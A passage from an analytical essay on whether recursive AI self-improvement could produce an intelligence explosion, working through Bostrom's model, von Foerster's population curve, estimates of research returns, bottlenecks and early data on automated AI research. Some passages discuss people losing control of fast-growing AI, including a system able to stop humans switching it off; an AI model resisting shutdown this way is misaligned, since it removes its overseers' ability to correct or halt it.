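The threshold at p = 1 is less sharp in practice than in theory, and people living through a thousandfold rise might care little which side of it they were on. With a at ¼ per year and a starting value of 1, the curve reaches infinity after 40 years if p = 1.1, is an ordinary exponential if p = 1, and grows more slowly than an exponential if p = 0.9. A thousandfold rise takes 20 years in the first case, 28 in the second and 40 in the third.

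No physical quantity reaches infinity. A computing facility has limited power, cooling, memory and bandwidth, and Jafari and colleagues add that physics sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit of information. Limits like these bend the curve before the blow-up date. However, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that a hyperbola may fit very closely until the quantity comes near some upper bound, so the Princeton CITP post goes too far in setting faster-than-exponential growth aside altogether because of such limits. If the bound is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the hyperbola fits for only a short time but over a huge range of ability. For example, if the bound is a million times the starting level, the four-year curve could still be roughly right at a hundred thousand times that level, which it reaches about twenty minutes before the blow-up date.

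### Bostrom's model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put design effort and difficulty into one equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Some of the effort comes from the project's engineers and the rest of the world, and some comes from the system itself. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system's own share becomes larger than the share from all other sources.

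In the simplest case, the system supplies all the effort, which equals its intelligence I, and recalcitrance stays at a constant k. Then dI/dt = I/k, so intelligence grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69k that may be short or long depending on k.

For a blow-up, Bostrom needs recalcitrance to fall. He supposes that before the crossover outside effort is constant and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. He considers this roughly in line with software progress plus Moore's law, the regular doubling of the computing power that a chip or a dollar provides. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if each further unit gets cheaper as the level rises, so recalcitrance has to be proportional to 1/I. Let I be 1 at the crossover, where the system and the outsiders contribute equally. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, the equation becomes

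dI/dt = cI(1 + I), with c = ln 2 / 18 months.

In the brackets, 1 stands for human effort and I for the system's own. The solution is I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18), with t in months. I reaches 2 after 7.5 months, when 2^(t/18) is 4/3, and goes to infinity at 18 months, when the right-hand side reaches 1. Both figures agree with Bostrom's, but the thousandfold rise, which he places within 17.9 months, takes 17.97.

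The time from the crossover to the blow-up exactly equals the doubling time before the crossover. If capacity had been doubling every ten years, the same model would put the blow-up ten years after the crossover. The 18 months are therefore an input taken from the history of computing, not a finding about intelligent machines.

Recalcitrance could also rise. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, suggests that a system might make the easy improvements first and then take longer and longer to find the rest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the system's growing effort, and growth eventually becomes linear. Bostrom does mention rising recalcitrance, although Benthall writes that he does not. He holds that intelligence could still rise fast despite a moderate increase in recalcitrance if effort grew quickly enough. The next table keeps Bostrom's effort (1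 + I) and starting speed, and changes only recalcitrance after the crossover.

| Level reached | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance rises with I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15.4 months |
| 4 | 12.2 months | 23.8 months | 4.5 years |
| 16 | 16.4 months | 4.6 years | 28 years |
| 1,000 | 18 months | 13.5 years | about 2,150 years |

An observer who saw only the first doubling would struggle to tell these cases apart, but for a thousandfold rise they differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

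Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance at about the human level. Owners could run a human-level program on more and faster computers. A program that had just learned to read well could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. The field might also lack a single insight that would carry a system from below human level to far above it. Thorstad accepts that more hardware and more reading would help, but sees no reason why they would help enough, or for long enough, to produce superintelligence. Reading the Library of Congress would give the program only knowledge that humanity already has. He regards the missing insight as a bare possibility for which Bostrom offers no evidence. The reading example is also dated, because today's language models take in vast amounts of text during training, long before anyone could call them human-level in every respect.

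Thorstad's most specific objection is to the 1/I rule. The history of chips does not show steady effort producing steady doublings. A group of economists whose work he relies on estimates that the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that hardware's recalcitrance increased.

That conclusion depends on what counts as a unit. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit, not to achieve one more doubling. With a doubling every two years, capacity rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, so a doubling at the end added about three million times as much capacity as one at the start. The later doubling took chip makers eighteen times as much effort, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware capacity, recalcitrance would have fallen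 almost as fast as Bostrom assumed. With the corrected rate, the blow-up in his model comes at about 23 months instead of 18.

The eighteen-fold figure therefore counts against Bostrom's model only when combined with Thorstad's point that intelligence has not risen in step with hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in players' ratings. If each doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount of intelligence, then an eighteen-fold rise in the effort needed for each doubling is an eighteen-fold rise in recalcitrance, and Bostrom's model does not yield even exponential growth for long. Chess ratings are logarithmic, however, so equal increases in rating multiply a player's odds of winning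 by equal factors. This dispute therefore also depends on Chalmers's unsolved problem of choosing a scale for intelligence. Bostrom does not supply the scale his model needs, on which past progress looks exponential and a system's design effort rises in proportion to its score.

### The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

Forecasters have been able to watch one famous hyperbola all the way to its blow-up date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* entitled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. With rounded constants, it is

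population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

The estimates were typically within about 7% of the curve. The paper's proposed explanation was that most animals compete when they are crowded, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can master its environment better and grow faster. This feedback has the same form as that of a machine that gets better at improving machines.

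The exact day was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that his paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way. The curve was fairly accurate for a time. It gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4 billion, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

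The formula then failed completely. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that, under the formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula gives about 480 billion people for July 2026, but Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts the figure at 8.3 billion. Population is growing by 0.83% a year, at which rate it would take more than eighty years to double. The United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

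The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and the global birth rate has since fallen by about half. Neither famine nor lack of space caused the slowdown. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, notes that von Foerster was right to assume that ingenuity would keep most of the world fed. Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, but the criticism is unfair to the paper as a whole. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster and his co-authors never expected the blow-up and wanted readers to think about how a society regulates itself. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and estimated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its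 level at the time. The birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much without such a mechanism.

Two thousand years of good fit did not prevent this. The authors were reassured that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point. That was correct as a measure of time, but the formula put all the growth from three billion people to infinity in that last 4%. Their margin of error was also misleading, because it allowed for noise in the data but not for the possibility that the formula was wrong. A web page with an adjustable version of the model, *End of the world in 2026?*, lets visitors move the blow-up to about 2100 and raise the exponent to 1.17, which also fits the historical estimates reasonably well.

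Hyperbolic growth lasts only as long as every link in its feedback loop holds. In the population loop, more people produced more ideas, more ideas fed more people, and better-fed people had more surviving children, until that last link failed. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) thinks that AI might restore it, since money would then buy more researchers directly, without parents having to raise them. If so, the failed prediction for 2026 is evidence against trusting a fitted curve, but not against the feedback loop that defenders of an intelligence explosion have in mind. They still have to show that each link in their own loop holds.

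### Why early data cannot settle the shape

The first rows of the table of values show why it is hard to tell the curves apart on a graph. After two years the exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves are at 1.22, 1.25 and 1.22, and a measurement error of a few per cent would hide the difference. For small kt, the exponential is close to 1 + kt + ½(kt)² and the hyperbola to 1 + kt + (kt)², so they first differ in the squared term, which is tiny early on. The logistic rule differs from the exponential one by kI²/K, which is negligible while I is far below the ceiling K.

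The ceiling is the most important thing to know about a logistic curve and the hardest to estimate. If the ceiling in the table were 1,000 instead of 100, the value in year 10 would be 2.71, compared with 2.72 with no ceiling. *Logistic equation and COVID-19* (2020), a study of the early pandemic, states that the final number of infections can't be estimated from the data until case counts visibly leave the exponential path, when many people are already ill. Some forecasters don't trust any estimate of a ceiling made before the midpoint of the curve, which comes in year 46 in the table.

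More data of the same kind may not help. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper on S-shaped curves such as the logistic, considers the spread of a new technology when the early figures come entirely from enthusiasts. If other people behave differently, those figures contain no information about when growth will slow or where it will stop, and a date predicted by fitting a curve to them gives only false certainty.

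Both sides in debates about AI can make this mistake. Extending an exponential assumes that there is no ceiling within the forecast range, while fitting an S-curve assumes that there is one. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The S-curve matches those data better than an exponential does in the paper's model, and it predicts a plateau in the near future, whereas METR's curve keeps climbing. Because the data come from before any plateau, the better match is only weak evidence that one is coming.

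### Speed, acceleration and discontinuity

People who call growth "explosive" may mean that it is fast, that it is getting faster, or that it comes as a jump with no warning. In definitions of the singularity, "discontinuity" means a break in human history, which smooth growth could cause, but here it means a jump with no warning.

- Speed without acceleration: a machine gains a thousand points every day, and the daily gain never changes.
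- Acceleration without speed: a quantity doubles in 400 years, then in 200, then in 100. Its growth is hyperbolic, and for centuries nobody alive notices much.
- Discontinuity without lasting speed or acceleration: programmers find Bostrom's missing insight, a system leaps from below human level to well above it overnight, and it then stays where it is for decades.

An intelligence explosion would cause people to lose control only if it moved too fast for them to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. The central concern about institutions in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, is that they would have to act much faster than they are designed to, without long deliberation or slow trial and error. Suppose that a government notices the first doubling in Bostrom's model and needs ten and a half months to act. If recalcitrance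 falls as 1/I, its measures take effect at the moment of the blow-up. If recalcitrance is constant, they take effect when the system is about three and a half times as capable as at the crossover.

Acceleration matters because it can produce this speed and because it misleads planners. In Bostrom's model, I has reached only 2.4 after nine months, halfway to the blow-up date, and someone who judged the danger by progress so far would think there was plenty of time. But a loss of control does not require acceleration, since steady exponential growth with a short enough doubling time would also be too fast for a legislature to keep up with. Acceleration does not imply a loss of control either, because growth that speeds up from a very low rate may level off while people can still keep pace. People could also lose control without fast or accelerating growth, by slowly coming to depend on machines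 as Butler described.

A discontinuity is not necessary either. Hyperbolic growth is smooth until its final moment, and anyone measuring the right quantity would be warned by its shrinking doubling times. A jump would come without that warning, and Bostrom describes how one could arise if part of a system improved unnoticed for years because another part was still doing all the useful work. Whether people could recover would depend on how capable the system was after the jump. They might have years to study a system they could still switch off, but if it could already prevent them from doing so, its later rate of growth would make little difference to them.

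## Whether accelerating growth could last

Growth would have to keep accelerating through many doublings to open a wide gap between machines and people. Thorstad doubts that it would, and holds that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He also gives four reasons to expect growth to slow: new ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physics and scarce resources set limits, and huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance.

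### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. For every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad grants that machines would cope better than people with a large stock of existing knowledge, which is one thing that slows human researchers, but machines would also run out of easy discoveries.

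Defenders of an intelligence explosion mostly accept this. Their reply is that a new drug does not do drug research, whereas a better AI system can do AI research. The research effort therefore rises along with the difficulty, and what matters is which rises faster. Economists have a standard model for this. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a system does with a given amount of computing power, and let R be the amount of research under way. Then

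growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower they partly get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder as the software improves. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down, as Thorstad expects.

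Suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computer hardware. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. The ratio r is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

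If λ = 1 and r = 1.25, then β is 0.8 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, so ten doublings of A multiply the growth rate by 2², or 4. If λ = 1 and r = 0.8, then β is 1.25 and the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.25), so ten doublings divide it by 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The last row of the table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
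| Growth rate after ten doublings | 4 times faster | unchanged | 5.7 times slower |
| Time for ten doublings | 2.9 years | 5 years | 12.3 years |

Slowing growth can still be fast for a while. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after machines take over AI research. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the one before, but five doublings, a roughly thirtyfold improvement, still happen within ten months.

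The model also changes the meaning of Thorstad's main example, an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that the research effort needed to double chip capacity rose eighteen-fold. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. For growth to stay steady in the model, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so r is the number of doublings in capacity divided by the number of doublings in research effort. For chips, r was about 5, far above 1, even though ideas for better chips became much harder to find.

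*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips power better tools for designing chips. This feedback loop did not produce explosive growth in the chip industry, but people did most of the research, and their number did not rise in proportion to the power of the chips. So Thorstad is right that discoveries get harder, but we cannot tell whether accelerating growth could last until someone estimates r for AI software.

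### Estimates of the returns to research

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who work on trends in AI, published estimates of the returns to software research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes their study as the most detailed so far. For computer vision, they compared the fall in the computing power needed to train a program to a fixed standard with the rise in the number of researchers in the field. Their central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for problems such as scheduling), 1.6 for the amount of data that programs need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. None of these figures is for language models, the basis of today's leading systems.

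*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) used these estimates to answer critics such as Thorstad. A reader who checked the draft against the original source found that the lower end of the range for computer vision should be 0.82, not 0.082, and that the central estimate for linear programming was 1.08, not 1.51. Kirk-Giannini accepted the first correction. On the second, he replied that the draft was meant to use the simpler of Erdil's two methods, which depends less on the choice of model, and that another figure should therefore rise from 1.58 to 1.66. The estimated returns in linear programming are therefore roughly 1.5 or 1.1 depending on the method, a large difference when the threshold is 1.

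Their own growth model also has a parameter, γ (gamma), for how fast AI research labour rises with effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. They set γ to 1 by default. If research labour, R, rises only as A^γ, growth accelerates when γ × r is above 1, so an r of 1.4 with a γ of 0.7 gives 0.98, which is too low for an explosion. The same reader objected that a chatbot with twice as long to think does not give answers twice as good, and that copies of one researcher would think alike. Kirk-Giannini answered that the copies would work on many tasks in parallel instead of all improving one answer. This reply works if AI research offers enough separate tasks, but it makes γ = 1 an assumption about how research divides up, which nobody has measured.

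Eth and Davidson used their judgement to adjust the estimates. They first raised them to an r of about 1 to 4, because better training methods combine with other improvements and because efficiency figures leave out new abilities. They then cut r to about 0.5 to 2, because computing power was growing during all the historical progress and would not grow in a software-only explosion. In another 2025 analysis, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

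The data behind all of this are weak. Nobody measures research effort directly, and counting researchers ignores changes in their skill and equipment. Efficiency and the number of researchers have both tended to grow at fairly steady rates, so an estimate of r is often little more than one growth rate divided by the other. For computer algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by 7% yearly growth in programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an r of 4. If the number of people actually working on those algorithms grew by 20% a year, r would be 1.4. Eth and Davidson advise treating their estimate with particular skepticism.

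The figures for computer vision also measure the computation needed to train a program, but the number of automated researchers that a given stock of hardware can support depends on the computation needed to run each one. An average over past decades is weak evidence about later returns, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that is possible.

The newest estimate also leaves open whether accelerating growth could last. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of progress that most earlier models combine. Efficiency is the amount of research a unit of computing power does on tasks that AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. A model that combines the two implies that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT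 models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. In a model that separates them, each has its own return, and growth keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

| Estimate | Coverage | Return | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, hardware fixed | – | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
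| Tadepalli | efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Tadepalli | capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Every range in the table includes 1. Tadepalli ran simulations with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and 49% ended in an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress affects the outcome most. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

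A second 2026 calculation covers the present, when people still do much of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From AI engineers' reports about their own work, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents came into use. They call this a back-of-the-envelope result and add that the figure has been rising. The two papers are compatible, because feedback that is too weak to sustain acceleration while machines do part of the research could become strong enough once they do nearly all of it.

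Cunningham and colleagues also list what AI companies could publish to narrow the uncertainty: how fast their software becomes more efficient, how they divide research spending between staff and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Until companies publish this information, r values of 0.8 and 1.25 are both reasonable guesses, even though they lead to opposite forecasts.

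### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent on work that machines can speed up. If machines do that work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, and if they do it a hundred times faster, just under 11. Even if they do it instantly, the other ten days remain, so the project can never go more than ten times faster. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and concludes that fast and lasting self-improvement would have to overcome every major bottleneck, since one is enough to slow it.

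The arithmetic is right, but the limit rises as machines take over more of the work. When they can do 99% of it, the limit is a hundredfold, and at 99.9% it is a thousandfold. Acceleration could therefore continue as long as the share of work that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough. Tadepalli's capability return measures how fast that share shrinks. It is well above 1 because, according to METR's data, the length of task that AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks become rarer at a regular rate as they get longer, so each doubling puts roughly the same proportion of the remaining tasks within reach.

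That regularity is the weak point in the reply. Some research tasks, such as judging which idea is worth a month of work, may be hard for machines for reasons other than their length. If machines remained unable to do 1% of the work indefinitely, the ceiling would not rise above a hundredfold.

The example may also set the ceiling too low, because it assumes that extra progress on one task never makes up for slow progress on another. Economists measure how easily one thing can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 0 when no replacement is possible and rises as replacement gets easier. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, which raises the ceiling from ten to about 370 times the original rate when people concentrate on the tenth of the tasks that machines cannot do.

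Even if AI research stopped accelerating once it reached ten times its old pace, progress would still be very fast. Ten years of research at the old pace would fit into one, and an institution that needs a year to respond would be ten times further behind.

#### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power that a software-only explosion could not increase. Suppose research output depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, and a company multiplies its researchers by a hundred without adding any computers. The effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If σ is 2, output rises about thirtyfold, and if σ is 1, tenfold. If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, and adding more researchers could never take it past double. Values of σ above 1 therefore favour an explosion,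 and values well below 1 stop it early.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on leading AI companies, but their two calculations disagreed. In the basic one, researchers could readily replace computing power. The other accounted for the continuing growth of the largest models, which makes experiments at their scale increasingly expensive, and it found that researchers could hardly replace computing power at all. The method infers σ partly from what companies pay for staff and computers, so it depends on companies dividing their budgets in the most productive way.

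Eth and Davidson think there are ways around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Large numbers of machine researchers could find the bugs in an experiment before it ran, stop it as soon as the answer was clear and learn more from the results. They could also focus on improvements that take little computing power, such as better prompts and better software around a finished model.

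How far better software can make up for fixed hardware depends mostly on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. If they are, companies can run a growing number of useful experiments on the same hardware as software improves. But if many improvements show up only in the largest models, companies can run no more of the experiments needed to find them, however efficient the software becomes. Eth and Davidson concede that the returns they estimated from historical data may therefore be too high. In the past, each new generation of hardware let researchers look for better algorithms at a scale nobody had tried before, which would not happen with fixed hardware.

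In the simulations behind Tadepalli's 49% figure, computing power only runs the automated researchers. The simulations leave out training new systems and running experiments, and a shortage of either could prevent an explosion that the simulations show.

#### The time it takes to go round the loop

Training a leading model takes about three months, and the model cannot begin work until training is finished. Eth and Davidson argue that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software became thirty times more efficient, for example, a company could cut training time to a third and still put ten times as much effective compute into the new model. By repeating this, companies could make training runs as short as they liked, so the delay would only postpone an explosion.

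The philosopher Toby Ord partly disagrees. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only finitely many trips can happen before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so growth cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, however large the gains. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some improvements, such as changes to the software around a model, take only seconds, but they are a small part of what makes a system better and would soon run out on their own.

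In Solomonoff's speed explosion, with no minimum doubling time, computing speed passes a million times its starting value just before the end of the fourth year. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take 46.5 months in total, and speed then doubles every month. It still passes a million times its starting value after about five years and two months. The minimum keeps speed from becoming infinite, but would make little difference to somebody who had to respond to these machines.

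Ord therefore expects an explosion, if there is one, to go through four phases. Growth starts out exponential at the speed of human research. Its percentage rate rises only in the second phase, while machines shorten the generation time. Growth then becomes exponential again at machine speed, and finally levels off as the systems approach some ceiling.

According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that spread between organisations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is. An estimate of r based on one company could therefore be too low for the whole field.

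### Physical limits and three feedback loops

Thorstad's examples of physical limits come from chips. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and quantum effects interfere at smaller sizes. Packing transistors more densely produces more heat than a circuit can safely shed, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually, and he thinks growth would slow while people or machines looked for ways around them.

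Nobody disputes that accelerating growth has limits, but people disagree about how far away they are and whether growth requires new chips at all. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems write better AI software for existing chips. In the chip technology loop, they also design better chips, which existing factories produce. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more chip factories and do the mining and transport this requires.

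| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a model | about 50% | about a trillionfold (10¹²) |
| Chip technology | many months to refit factories and make new chips | about 65% | about a millionfold (10⁶) |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | about a hundred-thousandfold (10⁵) |

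The last column refers to effective compute, and the figure for chip production assumes that all the energy comes from Earth. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would raise it by another factor of a billion. The loops would also reinforce one another. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three. All these percentages leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, and Forethought calls them very rough.

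The trillionfold figure for software is the product of two factors. The first machine that matches top human experts might take about 10²⁹ computing operations to train, whereas a person's learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴, so matching human efficiency would bring a factor of 10⁵. Forethought guesses that software could then become another 10⁷ times more efficient than the brain. There is very little evidence for this second factor. The first is also uncertain, because the figure for human learning leaves out the long evolution that shaped the newborn brain.

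A more distant physical limit allows a larger explosion without making one more likely. A trillionfold improvement is forty doublings. If the first takes six months and r stays at 1.25, all forty take less than four years. If r stays at 0.8, they take about 2,700 years, so diminishing returns end practical growth long before it reaches physical limits.

Growth could also stop well below what physics allows. Ord lists several lower ceilings: silicon chips may be much worse than the best possible computers, neural networks may be much worse than the best possible software, training data may lack information that nobody has written down, and the first systems may have faults that they cannot overcome. No one knows how far above human level these ceilings are, but Eth and Davidson, like Chalmers, think it would be a coincidence if they were only just above it. That is a good reason to expect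 machines to pass human level, but it is as consistent with a ceiling at ten times human level as with one at a million times.

The defenders' strongest point is that when one feedback loop slows, others can compensate. If software research runs into diminishing returns, better chips can supply more computing power, and a larger economy can pay for more research of every kind. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links between sectors. In its simple simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, growth became infinite within six years if machines did all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as automation advanced fast enough.

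Relying on chips and factories could delay the acceleration, however. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software and chip technology are not enough to speed up progress, which starts at about the pace of the early 2020s and accelerates only once robots build factories. Mines, power stations and factories are hard to hide and take years to build, so an explosion of this kind would give governments much more warning than one that took place entirely inside existing data centres.

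### Exponential inputs and linear gains

Thorstad's remaining objection is that even if computing power keeps growing, intelligence may not grow as quickly. He relies on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power produced linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for underground oil. If intelligence responds in the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in computing power, and hyperbolic growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster still.

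Forethought's own figures fit this pattern. It equates a trillionfold gain in effective compute with about four jumps in ability, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so each jump takes about a thousand times as much effective compute as the one before.

One answer is that the linear gains depend on the scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic (a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one) and nobody has settled on a scale for intelligence. Ord proves that switching to a logarithmic scale does not change whether intelligence reaches infinity by a certain date, because when a quantity reaches infinity, its logarithm does too.

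Another answer is that a constant gain per doubling produces larger gains per year as the doublings get shorter. In the example with r = 1.25 and a first doubling of six months, the tenth doubling takes about seven weeks. A program that gained the same number of rating points from each doubling would then be gaining them more than three times as fast as during the first.

This second answer works only if the feedback loop does not depend on the ability that rises so slowly. The number of copies of a researcher that can be run is proportional to effective compute, even if the quality of each copy rises only with the logarithm of effective compute. If many workers of fixed ability can share out the research, r could be above 1 and Thompson's finding would not weaken the case for accelerating growth. The finding would weaken it a lot for research that needs a better mind, since each step up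 in quality would require many times more effective compute than the last. Tadepalli's distinction between efficiency and capability also matters, because growth that came only from more copies would eventually be limited by tasks that none of the copies could do.

Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially. METR's measure of task length now qualifies, having doubled every few months for several years. But Ord compares it to an engineer's average time between failures. If a system stopped making mistakes on METR's type of task, the measure would go to infinity, even though the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Exponential growth in task length is therefore good evidence of rapid progress on work that resembles METR's tasks, but weaker evidence about other abilities.

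The linear gains matter most if Ord is right about a minimum generation time. Effective compute would then settle into ordinary exponential growth, and any ability that gains a fixed amount from each doubling would rise linearly. With one doubling a month, a system that gained 50 rating points per doubling would gain 600 a year. Its rating would rise steadily rather than explosively, but its odds against an opponent who did not improve would still grow more than thirtyfold each year.

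## What the automation of AI research shows so far

The published estimates of returns to research describe a loop in which machines do nearly all AI research. By late 2026, machines were doing a sizeable part of it, and AI companies had begun to publish figures on how much of the research machines did.

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends partly on the definition. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some companies count any contribution an AI system makes to better models, while others count only systems that do the work with full autonomy. Under the looser definition, it began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the article that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Fully autonomous self-improvement has not started. An intelligence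 explosion could happen with people still taking part, but machines would have to contribute more as they improve, and by enough that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

Four quantities are easy to confuse: the share of research work machines do, the speed of the research, the improvement in the resulting models, and the number of decisions left to people. A company could hand 90% of its programming to machines and gain little speed if its engineers spent the saved time checking the code. It could run experiments twice as fast and get no better models if the extra experiments tested poor ideas. Its models could also improve very fast while people still chose every experiment. The self-improvement loop requires the machines' share of the work, the speed of research and the models' capability to rise together, whereas loss of control depends more on who makes the decisions.

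In September 2026, Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki and others set out the evidence in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Their argument is mostly about the number of workers. Only thousands of people do research on the most advanced models. Once machines can do the same work, companies could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more, and those copies would help build better successors. The authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They know what happens inside the companies, but some also work for firms that benefit when people think their systems are powerful. They call the evidence preliminary. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they also accept that limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing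 returns or long training runs could prevent an explosion.

### How much of the work machines do

The paper reports that AI systems did 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. A task counts toward this figure if Claude can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. A task can therefore count even if a person has to finish it, and the figure does not show who chose the task.

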